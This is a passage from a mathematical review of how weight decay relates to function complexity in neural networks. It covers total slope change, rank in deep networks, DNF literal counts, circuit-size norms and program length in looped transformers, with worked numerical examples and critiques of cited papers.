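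The two sides are equal because the loss depends only on the function, so the best weights for any function are those with the smallest norm. The equation describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Some papers halve the sum of squares, some divide it by $L$, and some include the biases, which are constants that units add to their inputs. Unless stated otherwise, this section uses the full sum of squares without biases.

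In a ReLU network, one can work out part of the minimum by hand. A hidden unit with input weights $w$, bias $b$ and output weight $v$ contributes $v\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$ to the output. The rescaling that preserves the function, here multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a positive number $a$ and dividing $v$ by $a$, turns the unit's squared weights into

$$a^2\|w\|^2+\frac{v^2}{a^2}$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and the minimum is $2|v|\,\|w\|$. For example, a unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 16 has squared weights of 257. Taking $a=4$ makes both weights 4, which brings the sum down to 32. For a network with one hidden layer, the cost is therefore

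$$R_2(f)=\min\;2\sum_i|v_i|\,\|w_i\|$$

where the minimum is over all networks that compute $f$. (If the network normalises a unit's input, the scale of $w$ no longer affects the output, and this derivation fails.)

The penalty is now the sum of the units' sizes, where unit $i$ has size $|v_i|\,\|w_i\|$. Because these sizes are not squared, the penalty acts like an L1 penalty and can remove whole units. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, note that at least one best fit to $N$ examples uses at most $N+1$ units, however many the network has.

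### One hidden layer: the total change of slope

If there is only one input, each unit is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. It adds one kink to the function, and the unit's size is the change of slope at that kink. So the cost should depend on how much the slope changes in total, and Savarese and colleagues proved that it does:

$$R_2(f)=2\max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right)$$

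The integral is the total change of slope, including the jumps at kinks. The other term covers functions such as the straight line $f(x)=x$, whose slope never changes. A network needs two units to build this line, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, and their squared weights sum to 4. The function $|x|$ changes slope by 2 and also needs squared weights that sum to 4.

Joining neighbouring points with straight lines fits them with the smallest possible weight norm. Other functions often achieve the same norm, since a gradual turn adds up to the same change of slope as a sharp one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with a weak weight penalty. Both networks reached the smallest possible norm, but they computed different functions. Even perfect minimisation of the weight norm may therefore not determine which function a network learns.

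A function with a low cost always has a short approximate description, but its exact description can be much longer. On an interval of length 1, $\sqrt{V/4\epsilon}+1$ straight pieces are enough to match any function with total slope change $V$ to within $\epsilon$. For $V=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that makes 16 pieces, which take a few hundred bits to write down. A function with a thousand kinks of size 0.001 at random positions also has a total slope change of 1, but giving those positions to the nearest millionth takes more than 11,000 bits.

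The converse fails badly. The line $y=1000x$ costs a thousand times as much as $y=x$, but its program is only a few bits longer.

With several inputs, there is a further complication. A unit now bends the function along an entire plane through the input space, so to make a bump in one place the network must combine many creases that cancel everywhere else. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the cost with the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans, which replaces a function by its integrals over all planes. For a smooth, integrable function of $d$ inputs, with $d$ odd, one takes the integral $\mathcal{R}f(w,b)$ over the plane with direction $w$ and offset $b$, differentiates it $d+1$ times with respect to the offset, and adds up the absolute values:

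$$R_2(f)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d-1}}\int\!\!\int\left|\partial_b^{\,d+1}\,\mathcal{R}f(w,b)\right|dw\,db$$

With one input this reduces to twice the total change of slope.

Squeezing a bump to a tenth of its width at the same height multiplies its weight penalty by ten. Ongie and colleagues point out that this is desirable, because otherwise the fit with the smallest penalty would be a spike at every training point. The penalty also involves more derivatives as the number of inputs grows, so a function must be smoother to keep it finite. Take the bump $(1-r^2)^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and the function is zero beyond $r=1$. Its penalty is about 93 with three inputs but infinite with five, even though the program that computes it hardly changes. An infinite penalty means that networks need ever larger weights as they approximate the function more closely.

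Another of their examples is the pyramid $\max(0,\,1-|x_1|-|x_2|)$, which requires an infinite weight norm with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, nine weights of size 1 are enough. Four units in the first layer compute $\max(0,x_1)$, $\max(0,-x_1)$, $\max(0,x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_2)$, and one unit in the second layer subtracts their sum from 1 and sets negative results to 0. Whether the pyramid counts as simple therefore depends on the architecture.

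### Folding an interval ten times

For a finite example of the same dependence, consider the tent map

$$T(x)=2\max(0,x)-4\max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)$$

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half, so applying it folds the interval in two. Applying it ten times gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. The slope changes by 2,048 at each of the 1,023 kinks inside the interval and by 1,024 at each end. The total slope change is 2,097,152, so a network with one hidden layer needs squared weights that sum to 4,194,304.

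A deep network can apply the tent map ten times in succession. In the formula, each application has input weights 1 and 1, output weights 2 and −4, and a bias of −½. Their squares add up to 22.25, or 222.5 for all ten applications. Rescaling the units as above lowers the sum for each application to $2(2+4)=12$, not counting biases. The total is then 120, spread over 20 layers of weights.

Whether depth makes the zigzag simpler depends on how one combines the norms of the layers. Adding their squares gives a total tens of thousands of times smaller for the deep network than for the shallow one (120 against four million). Multiplying the norms reverses the order, giving about 60 million for the deep network and 2.1 million for the shallow one. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, warn against comparing such totals at different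 depths for this reason.

It is fairer to compare the zigzag with another function at the same depth, such as a ramp that is flat up to zero and then has slope 1,024. A 20-layer network can compute this ramp with a chain of weights all equal to $\sqrt2$, which multiply to 1,024 and whose squares sum to 40. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) proves a bound for networks of any depth, which implies that no 20-layer network with a slope of 1,024 anywhere can have a smaller sum of squared weights.

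| Function | 2 layers of weights | 20 layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp with slope 1,024 | 2,048 | 40 |
| Tent map applied ten times | 4,194,304 | between 40 and 120 |

With one hidden layer, the weight penalty for the zigzag is 2,048 times that for the ramp, but with 20 layers it is at most three times as large. Each extra fold multiplies the penalty by four in the shallow network. In a deep network, an extra fold needs two more layers and adds at most 12 to the penalty. A program for the zigzag only has to contain the tent map and the number of folds, so adding folds barely lengthens it. Depth therefore brings the penalty closer to program length for functions that repeat a step, although an ordinary deep network still needs a separate copy of the weights for every repetition.

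### How many examples each depth needs

Parkinson and colleagues avoid the problem of comparing norms by asking how many training examples a learner needs. They compare two learners, each of which finds the best trade-off between fitting the examples and keeping the representation cost low. One uses networks with one hidden layer and the other uses networks with two hidden layers, both of unlimited width. The input is a pair of $d$-dimensional unit vectors. The target function multiplies their inner product by $\sqrt d$ and applies a sawtooth with $3d$ cycles to the result.

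A network with two hidden layers can reach any fixed accuracy with a number of examples proportional to $d^{15}$. With only one hidden layer, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the learner has at least $2^{Cd}$ examples, for some constant $C$. This is true even if an oracle that knows the true function sets the strength of the penalty.

The proof shows how a preference for small weights can make a learner choose the wrong function. A shallow network can fit $m$ random examples of this kind with a weight penalty that grows only slightly faster than $m$. But every shallow network that comes close to the target has a penalty that is exponential in $d$. Unless the number of examples is also exponential in $d$, some wrong function fits them all with a much smaller penalty than the right one, so the learner prefers it. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the target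 with a small penalty, because one layer can approximate the inner product and the other can compute the sawtooth.

In the same setting, any target that the shallow learner can learn from polynomially many examples (a number that grows like some fixed power of $d$) can also be learned from polynomially many with two hidden layers, so there is no comparable result in the other direction. The extra layer can copy its input with only a modest increase in the norm of the weights.

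The sawtooth gets steeper without limit as $d$ grows, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such functions may not represent many practical tasks. The bound of $d^{15}$ is $10^{15}$ for $d=10$, though they expect the true requirement to be much smaller. They assume that the learner finds the best trade-off, and leave open what gradient descent would do. Still, the theorem is a counterexample to the idea that a small weight norm favours the right function whatever the architecture.

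### Very deep networks and rank

Adding more layers changes what the cost measures. The clearest case is a deep linear network, which has no ReLU and just multiplies its input by a series of matrices. The product is a single matrix $A$. Any matrix stretches space by certain factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values $s_k$, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. To stretch a direction by $s_k$ using $L$ layers, the cheapest method is to stretch it by $s_k^{1/L}$ in each. The cost is therefore

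$$R_L(A)=L\sum_k s_k^{2/L}$$

a formula that Jacot credits to Dai and colleagues. As an example, compare a matrix that stretches one direction by 5 with a matrix that stretches two directions by 3 and 4:

| Layers of weights | One direction, by 5 | Two directions, by 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| 100 | 103.3 | 205.0 |

With a single layer, the two matrices have the same penalty. With 100 layers, each direction adds about 1 per layer to the penalty, whatever its stretching factor, so the penalty per layer is close to the matrix's rank. As the network gets deeper, the penalty depends more on the number of directions and less on how much the matrix stretches them.

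A low-rank matrix has a shorter description than most matrices, but rank captures only one kind of regularity. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, then 19,900 numbers determine it. Copying 100 inputs to 100 outputs is also easy to describe, yet its matrix has rank 100, so its penalty is 100 per layer. A random rank-one matrix of the same dimensions, with a stretching factor of 1, has a penalty of only 1 per layer, although it takes 199 numbers to describe.

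Jacot extends the idea of rank to non-linear networks, using two definitions. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest $k$ for which the function can be split into two steps, $g$ and then $h$, where $g$ passes only $k$ numbers on to $h$. (Both steps have to be continuous and made up of finitely many linear pieces.) He proves that

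$$\text{Jacobian rank}\;\le\;\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R_L(f)}{L}\;\le\;\text{bottleneck rank}$$

The upper bound comes from a network in which a few layers compute $g$, a few compute $h$, and all the layers between them copy $k$ numbers. Each copying layer adds $k$ to the sum of squared weights, and as the network gets deeper, these layers account for nearly all of the total. Jacot conjectures, but has not proved, that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

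In this limit the cost is a very coarse measure. Every non-constant function with a single input has rank one by both definitions, so a straight line and the ten-fold zigzag have the same cost per layer. Rank-one functions can also memorise any finite training set, by projecting the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide and then following a path through the labels in order. Such a function passes all its inputs through one number but stores every label, so it is not simple in the usual sense. Jacot shows that if the network is deep enough, the best solution of the weight-decay objective is approximately of this rank-one type, even when the true function has a higher rank.

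More data counteracts this. A rank-one solution fits the labels with a path that gets longer, and therefore steeper, as labels are added, and at any finite depth a steeper path needs larger weights. The size of the weights needed for the true function doesn't depend on the number of examples. So there should be a range of depths at which a solution of the correct rank needs smaller weights than a rank-one solution, and this range grows with the dataset.

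In one of Jacot's experiments, a 13-layer network learned a function of rank 4, with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, from 500 examples. After training, its middle layers used about four dimensions. He never saw gradient descent produce a rank below the true one, even in very deep networks, and suspects that it stops at local minima. If so, training works better in these networks because it doesn't reach the global minimum of the penalised loss. That is a problem for an explanation of weight decay that relies on both the second and the third premise.

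Another experiment suggests that a preference for low rank doesn't require weight decay. Jacot trained networks to separate four classes of points in the plane. With two layers, three class regions met in some places, but with nine layers they never did, as one would expect from a rank-one function. Adding an L2 penalty barely changed the shape of the regions. Jacot's explanation is that the cross-entropy loss favours small norms even without a penalty, because training keeps making the network more confident about examples it classifies correctly.

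### Low rank in trained networks

The results on rank above concern the best solution for a given penalty. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) instead derives low rank from the steps that SGD takes, without assuming that it finds a good solution.

Their argument is short. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a fully connected layer's weight matrix is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which has a rank of at most one. A batch of $B$ examples gives an average of $B$ such matrices, with a rank of at most $B$. Meanwhile, weight decay multiplies the existing weights by $1-2\mu\lambda$ at every step, where $\mu$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. After enough steps, little is left of the initial weights or of early updates, and the matrix is approximately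 a sum of recent updates. If its norm settles down, it is eventually within a relative error of $\epsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

$$\frac{B\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}$$

For convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many patches of an image, one has to multiply this by the number of patches.

The bound doesn't depend on the width of the network, but it is usually loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.008. For a relative error of 30%, the bound on the rank is about 7,100. With a batch size of 128, a penalty strength of 0.0005 and a relative error of 1%, the bound is about 6.8 million, far more than the number of rows in any of their matrices.

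The bound also does not depend on the data or on the function the network learns, so it would hold even if the labels were random. It shows that SGD with weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of old updates, which is different from a preference for simple functions, even if both lead to low rank.

The experiments matched the predicted trends. Galanti and colleagues trained several kinds of network, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices. Without weight decay, batch size barely affected the rank.

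The effect on test performance is less clear. They call it "marginal" in the abstract, and say in the paper that low rank isn't crucial for good generalisation but is associated with a slight improvement. Their evidence is that, among networks that all fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower ranks and higher test accuracy. But smaller batches also make the gradients noisier, which may improve generalisation for reasons unrelated to rank.

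*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the strength of weight decay varies. Stronger decay lowers the rank, and too much makes the weights collapse towards zero. Moderate decay can give better results than none, and even networks trained with very strong decay still generalise, at a much lower rank. Again, the change in rank comes with other changes, because weight decay also affects the size of the weights and the course of training.

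Low rank has at least one practical use. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) considers networks trained with an L2 penalty on separate tasks whose inputs are nearly perpendicular. Adding up the networks' weight matrices gives a single network that does well on all the tasks. The networks barely interfere with each other because each one's weights occupy only a few directions, and these differ between networks. This is good evidence that weight decay removes directions a task doesn't need, but weaker evidence of a preference for simple functions, since weights confined to a few directions can still compute a complicated function.

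## Weight norm and circuit size

Two results connect a weight norm to the number of computing steps, which neither the bending of a function nor its rank measures. One restricts the weights to three values, which turns a two-layer network into a logical formula. The other uses residual networks and a different norm, and bounds the number of logic gates from above and below.

### Formulas written as weights

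*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take $n$ bits as input and output 0 or 1. Any function of this kind can be written as an OR of ANDs, called disjunctive normal form (DNF). For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1" becomes ($a$ AND NOT $b$) OR (NOT $a$ AND $b$). Each bracket is a term, and each appearance of a variable, negated or not, is a literal, so this formula has two terms and four literals.

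In these networks each hidden unit represents one term. Its weight is 1 for a variable that appears unnegated in the term, −1 for a variable that appears negated, and 0 for the rest, and its bias is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. The unit for "$a$ AND NOT $b$" therefore computes $\max(0,a-b)$, which is 1 when $a=1$ and $b=0$, and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds up the units with weights of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if the total is above zero, so it computes the OR of the terms with weight 1. A final switch can reverse all the outputs.

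Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, had already used a construction of this kind to show that $2^{n-1}$ hidden units are enough for any Boolean function of $n$ bits. The network uses one hidden unit for each input that the function maps to 1. If the function maps more than half of the inputs to 1, the network instead uses one unit for each input mapped to 0 and negates the result.

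Every non-zero weight in the first layer is 1 or −1, so the sum of squares is the number of non-zero weights, which is the number of literals. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, concludes that

$$\min_{W^{(1)}}\|W^{(1)}\|_2^2=K_{\text{DNF}}(f)$$

where $W^{(1)}$ ranges over all first layers that compute $f$ and $K_{\text{DNF}}(f)$ is the number of literals in the shortest DNF. Take the function that returns the first of seven bits. Listing every input with the answer 1 takes 64 terms of seven literals, a norm of 448, but the shortest formula is a single literal and has a norm of 1. The L1 norm gives the same numbers, and including the output layer adds 1 for each term.

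The proof is easy because the network is a DNF in another notation. It works only because the weights are restricted to a fixed grid. If the weights and biases could take any real value, shrinking them all by the same factor would leave every answer unchanged, since only the sign of the total matters. Every function could then have a norm arbitrarily close to zero.

### Training with and without the penalty

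Weights limited to three values have no useful gradient, so Mingard trained the networks by random search. Each step proposes a change to one weight and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{-\kappa\,\Delta L-\lambda\,\Delta\|\theta\|_2^2}\right\}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the change in the training loss, $\Delta\|\theta\|_2^2$ the change in the norm, $\kappa=1000$ and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Run for long enough, this search draws networks from the posterior distribution instead of looking for the single best one. The inputs had seven bits, which makes 128 possible inputs. The networks had 128 hidden units, twice as many as they needed, and trained on 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the inputs. The remaining inputs served as the test set.

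Many of the target functions were parities, which return 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. Parities of one to four bits have shortest formulas of 1, 4, 12 and 32 literals. The networks eventually learned these without weight decay, but weight decay with $\lambda=0.01$ improved their test accuracy. On one four-bit parity, the network reached 89% test accuracy without weight decay. With weight decay it reached 100%, and its first layer contained exactly the eight terms of the shortest formula. Parities of six and seven bits need 192 and 448 literals. Test accuracy on these never rose above chance without weight decay, and adding it didn't fix this.

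Mingard also used exhaustive search to find the shortest formula that fits each training set. For parities of up to four bits, the networks trained with weight decay did nearly as well on the test set as these formulas, so the penalty had roughly the effect expected from the theory. A greedy search that always moved to one of the best neighbouring networks gave similar learning curves.

For seven-bit parity, test accuracy got worse with more training data. Mingard explains this with four-bit parity. If the learner sees the first four of the 16 inputs (0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011), the simplest fit is the parity of the last two bits, which is right on a third of the other inputs. After the first eight inputs, the simplest fit is the parity of the last three bits, which is wrong on every remaining input. A term that leaves out a variable gives the same answer for two inputs that differ only in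 that variable, while full parity always gives them opposite answers. A preference for short formulas therefore misleads the learner on this function.

The stated penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ is much too weak to explain the large drop in the norms that Mingard reports. Under the acceptance rule as written, removing a literal makes a network only 1% more probable, so a weight with no effect on the answers would be non-zero 66.4% of the time instead of 66.7%. The penalty in the actual runs was presumably stronger. Mingard also approximates the effect of weight decay as a factor of $e^{-\lambda K_{\text{DNF}}(f)}$ on the probability of each function. This approximation only holds if the penalty is strong enough for the networks with the smallest norm to account for most of the function's probability.

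### What parity costs

The shortest DNF can be a poor measure of how much computation a function takes. For the parity of ten bits, every term must include all ten variables, because a term that left one out would be true for both an odd and an even input. Each term therefore covers only one input, and the 512 odd inputs require 512 terms of ten literals each, or 5,120 literals. Negating the function doesn't shorten the formula, since there are also 512 even inputs. In general, the parity of $k$ bits needs $k\,2^{k-1}$ literals.

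A deeper circuit can combine the bits two at a time. "Exactly one of $a$ and $b$", also called XOR, is the parity of two bits, and nine XOR gates are enough for ten bits. At four AND, OR and NOT gates per XOR, that makes 36 gates. A deeper network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can do the same, using

$$a\;\text{XOR}\;b=\max(0,a-b)+\max(0,b-a)$$

Each XOR uses six non-zero weights, so nine use 54. Carrying unused bits past a layer uses four more, for a total of 58. The two-layer DNF network has 5,632 non-zero weights, including the output layer.

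Depth isn't the only reason for the difference. If a two-layer ReLU network can choose its biases freely, ten hidden units are enough. With $s$ for the number of ones among the inputs, parity is the zigzag

$$\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)-\dots-2\max(0,s-9)$$

After each unit is rescaled to balance its weights, the squared weights add up to about 120, not counting biases, compared with about 3,200 for the DNF network rescaled the same way. So with real-valued weights, the shortest DNF no longer determines the smallest norm, even with a single hidden layer.

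Mingard also trained ordinary two-layer ReLU networks of the same width with SGD. They differed significantly only in learning the large parities more easily. He attributes this to a slightly weaker preference for simple functions, but compact solutions like the zigzag could also contribute. Ordinary networks also don't have to use one unit per term. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that networks compute logical expressions through codes spread across several neurons.

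### Circuits that approximate real-valued functions

Jacot allows circuits of any depth and functions of real numbers. His circuits take in the binary digits of the input and return the binary digits of the output, so they usually only approximate the function. Let $C(f,\epsilon)$ be the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit whose root mean square error is at most $\epsilon$. The function has rate $\gamma$ if, for some constant $c$,

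$$C(f,\epsilon)\le c\,\epsilon^{-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=3$, for instance, halving the error may take eight times as many gates. Jacot turns this into a measure of size for functions:

$$\|f\|_{M^\gamma}=\max_\epsilon\;\epsilon\;C(f,\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$$

A set of functions is convex if it contains every average of its members. Jacot proves that the set of functions with $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}\le1$ is convex up to a constant when $\gamma>2$, meaning that the average of any number of these functions has norm at most $c_\gamma$, which depends on $\gamma$ but not on the number of functions. This is unexpected because the obvious way to average a thousand functions is to build a thousand circuits.

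The proof replaces the full average with a random sample. A sample of $s$ functions has an error of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, so about $\epsilon^{-2}$ functions are enough. Computing each of them to within $\epsilon$ would still be wasteful, so the construction uses crude circuits for many functions and precise circuits for a few. For $\gamma=4$ and $\epsilon=1/16$, leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

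| Error of each circuit | Functions sampled | Gates per function | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 1/2 | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| 1/4 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Each row after the top one adds a correction to the row above it. The corrections get smaller, so averaging them accurately takes fewer samples. The total is about 127,000 gates, less than twice the number for a single function at the same accuracy. If $\gamma$ is below 2, precise circuits need so few gates that the sampling, at about $\epsilon^{-2}$ gates, accounts for most of the total and the argument fails. Jacot therefore calls $\gamma>2$ the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the standard name for random sampling methods.

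Convexity is attractive because every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, but it doesn't make small circuits easy to find. Jacot rewrites the problem as a search for a weighted sum of building blocks, each made from one circuit, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The number of building blocks grows exponentially with circuit size, so the search still takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. He hopes that when the right function is a sum of small circuits, the search time depends on the size of the largest circuit rather than the size of the whole sum.

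### Pruning a network at random

To link circuits to networks, Jacot uses residual networks with layers of the form

$$\alpha_\ell=\alpha_{\ell-1}+W_\ell\max(0,V_\ell\,\alpha_{\ell-1})$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is the list of values after layer $\ell$. He starts from a simple measure of the weights:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)=\sum_i|\theta_i|\,\left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\right\|$$

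Each term is the size of a weight times the root-mean-square sensitivity, over inputs, of the output to that weight.

This measure tells us how many connections one can delete. Multiply each weight by a random number with mean 1, namely a Poisson count with mean $\lambda_i$ divided by $\lambda_i$. If $\lambda_i$ is small, the result is usually zero, and otherwise the weight becomes much larger to compensate. Write $a_i$ for the weight's contribution to $R_{\text{lin}}$. To a first approximation, the expected squared error is $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$, and at most $\sum_i\lambda_i$ weights are non-zero on average. For a given error $\epsilon$, the best choice is $\lambda_i=a_iR_{\text{lin}}/\epsilon^2$, which leaves at most

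$$\frac{R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

connections. For example, if a million weights each contribute 0.00001, then $R_{\text{lin}}=10$, and 10,000 connections are enough for an error of 0.1. A circuit can carry out the pruned network's arithmetic with a number of gates that is the same up to logarithmic factors. The size of the original network doesn't matter.

The approximation ignores what happens when many weights change at once. For a rigorous proof, Jacot replaces $R_{\text{lin}}$ with

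$$R(\theta)^{2/3}=\min_{D}\sum_\ell\big\|D_\ell\,|W_\ell|\,|V_\ell|\,C_{\ell-1}\big\|_1^{2/3}+\dots$$

where the dots stand for similar terms for the input and output matrices. The matrix $C_{\ell-1}$ contains the largest value that each coordinate of layer $\ell-1$ can take, and $D_\ell$ bounds how strongly the output can respond to each coordinate of layer $\ell$. The measure is still a weighted L1 norm, and $2R(\theta)$ is never smaller than $R_{\text{lin}}(\theta)$.

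Weight decay does not account for these sensitivities. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can change the L2 norm but not $R_{\text{lin}}$, because the sensitivities change in the opposite direction. Jacot chose his measure partly to avoid the problems of the L2 norm, which becomes a kind of rank in very deep ordinary networks. The residual architecture also helps, because a residual layer can copy its input with all its weights at zero, whereas copying accounts for most of the norm in an ordinary deep network.

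### From circuits to networks and back

The pruning argument shows that a network with small $R(\theta)$ has a small circuit. For the converse, Jacot turns circuits into networks by representing true and false as 1 and −1 and replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each of these. Minimum and maximum pass on only one of their inputs, so small changes never grow and the weights' influence on the output stays modest however deep the circuit is. Ten-bit parity can thus be computed without 512 terms, by a residual network whose $R(\theta)$ is at most a constant times a measure of parity's small circuit.

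To state the combined result, let $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ be small if residual networks can approximate $f$ to within $\epsilon$ with $R(\theta)$ no larger than about $\epsilon^{1-\omega}$. For every $\omega>1$ and every small $\delta>0$, up to constant factors,

$$\|f\|_{M^{2\omega+\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{R^\omega}\;\lesssim\;\|f\|_{M^{\omega-\delta}}+\|f\|_{C^{1/(\omega-\delta)}}$$

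The $C$ terms measure smoothness: $\|f\|_{C^\alpha}$ is the smallest $c$ for which $|f(x)-f(y)|\le c\,|x-y|^\alpha$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. If we ignore these terms, the right-hand inequality implies that circuits of size $\epsilon^{-\omega}$ give networks with small norms, and the left-hand inequality implies that networks with small norms give circuits of size about $\epsilon^{-2\omega}$. Going from a circuit to a network and back can therefore square the number of gates. Minimising $R(\theta)$ guarantees a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible size, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

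The two sides also measure circuits differently. The right side uses the worst error over all inputs instead of the average, and its gate count depends on how the gates are arranged. With $n_\ell$ gates in layer $\ell$, the count is $\big(\sum_\ell n_\ell^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$, so 100 gates count as 100 in a single layer but as 1,000 in a chain with one gate per layer. Jacot says the count exceeds the true number of gates by at most a factor of the cube root of the number of layers, but his own steps give the square root, which matches the factor of 10 for the chain. He thinks both differences between the sides probably come from the method of proof.

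The squaring may be more fundamental. Jacot suggests that the worst case might arise only when the best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. For functions composed of smooth steps, he can guarantee a rate of $(d+3)/k$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the hardest step and $k$ is its number of derivatives. The optimal rate is $d/k$. With $d=10$ and $k=2$, the guaranteed rate is 6.5 and the optimal rate is 5, while squaring the circuit size would give 10.

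Smoothness appears on both sides of the theorem and affects which functions count as simple. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, needs only a small circuit to compare the input with the threshold. But no continuous network can match this function at every input, so the step function's norm $\|f\|_{R^\omega}$ is infinite for every $\omega$. Jacot accepts that the norm captures a mixture of computability and regularity. Like the norms of shallow networks, it assigns infinite complexity to some functions with very short programs.

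### Error rates and the language-model exponent

Jacot also derives how fast the test error falls with the number of examples. Suppose a function fits $N$ examples exactly and its norm $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}$ is bounded. A circuit within $\epsilon$ of it has about $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$ gates, and there are few enough circuits of that size that the squared error from picking the wrong one is about $\epsilon^{-\gamma}/N$, ignoring logarithms. Adding the approximation error $\epsilon^2$ and choosing the best $\epsilon$ gives a mean squared error of order

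$$N^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$$

At $\gamma=3$ the exponent is 0.4, so ten times as much data cuts the bound by 60%. If we know only that a function of 1,000 inputs has limited slope, the exponent is 0.002, and ten times as much data cuts the bound by only 0.5%. A learner that minimises $R(\theta)$ instead of circuit size may lose part of this advantage. For example, squaring the circuit size doubles $\gamma$ from 3 to 6 and lowers the exponent from 0.4 to 0.25.

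Jacot uses the formula in reverse to argue that language models are well inside the convex regime. He cites an error rate of $N^{-0.095}$ and infers that $\gamma\approx18$. His formula actually gives

$$\gamma=\frac{2}{0.095}-2\approx19$$

and 18 is what one gets after rounding 0.095 to 0.1. The discrepancy is harmless, since any exponent below 0.5 corresponds to $\gamma>2$. The inference itself is less secure. The exponent comes from a paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues from 2020, so it describes language models that are now several generations old. It also concerns cross-entropy loss, whereas the theorem is about squared error. And the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error of a learner that keeps the norm small. A slow improvement with more data could mean that language needs very large circuits, but it could also mean that training finds unnecessarily complex ones.

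Whether training minimises $R(\theta)$ is an open question. Jacot proves nothing about convergence, and calls his theorem just the first step towards proving that networks implicitly minimise circuit size. His preliminary work suggests that barriers between solutions disappear in very large networks, and that the main difficulty is proving that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. $R_{\text{lin}}$ is differentiable and convex as a penalty on functions, which could help with a convergence proof, but the bounds on circuit size hold for $R$, which is harder to differentiate and not exactly convex. Finding a differentiable, convex measure for which these bounds hold is a goal Jacot sets for future work.

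## Weight norm and program length

Circuits and ordinary deep networks need new gates or weights each time they repeat a step, and programs don't, so a weight norm can only track program length in a network that loops. Musat studies looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same layer again and again. He proves that for these networks

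$$\frac{1}{\delta^p}\,\min_{\theta\text{ computes }f}\|\theta\|_p^p\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

Here $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of $|w|^p$ over all weights, so $p=1$ gives the L1 norm and $p=2$ gives the sum of squares. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$ and at most $M$ in absolute value. The sign $\sim$ means the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program for $f$, grows without limit.

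If the shortest program for $f$ is 1,000,000 bits long, $\log_2 K(f)$ is 19.9 and the right-hand side is about 50,000. To leading order, a network with about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size $\delta$ can therefore compute the same function as the million-bit program, and no network with a smaller norm can.

### From a network to a program

One half of the proof turns any network into a program. Suppose $k$ of the network's weights are non-zero. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero always has the value zero, so deleting it does not change the function. That leaves at most about $k$ neurons, and their connections fit into a few tables, each with at most about $k$ rows and columns.

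The program goes through each table row by row. It states how many non-zero entries the row has, and then gives the column of each. A column number takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The row counts and the values of the weights take a number of bits that grows only in proportion to $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$. If all the non-zero weights have size $\delta$, this quantity is simply $k$, and adding a simulator of fixed length gives

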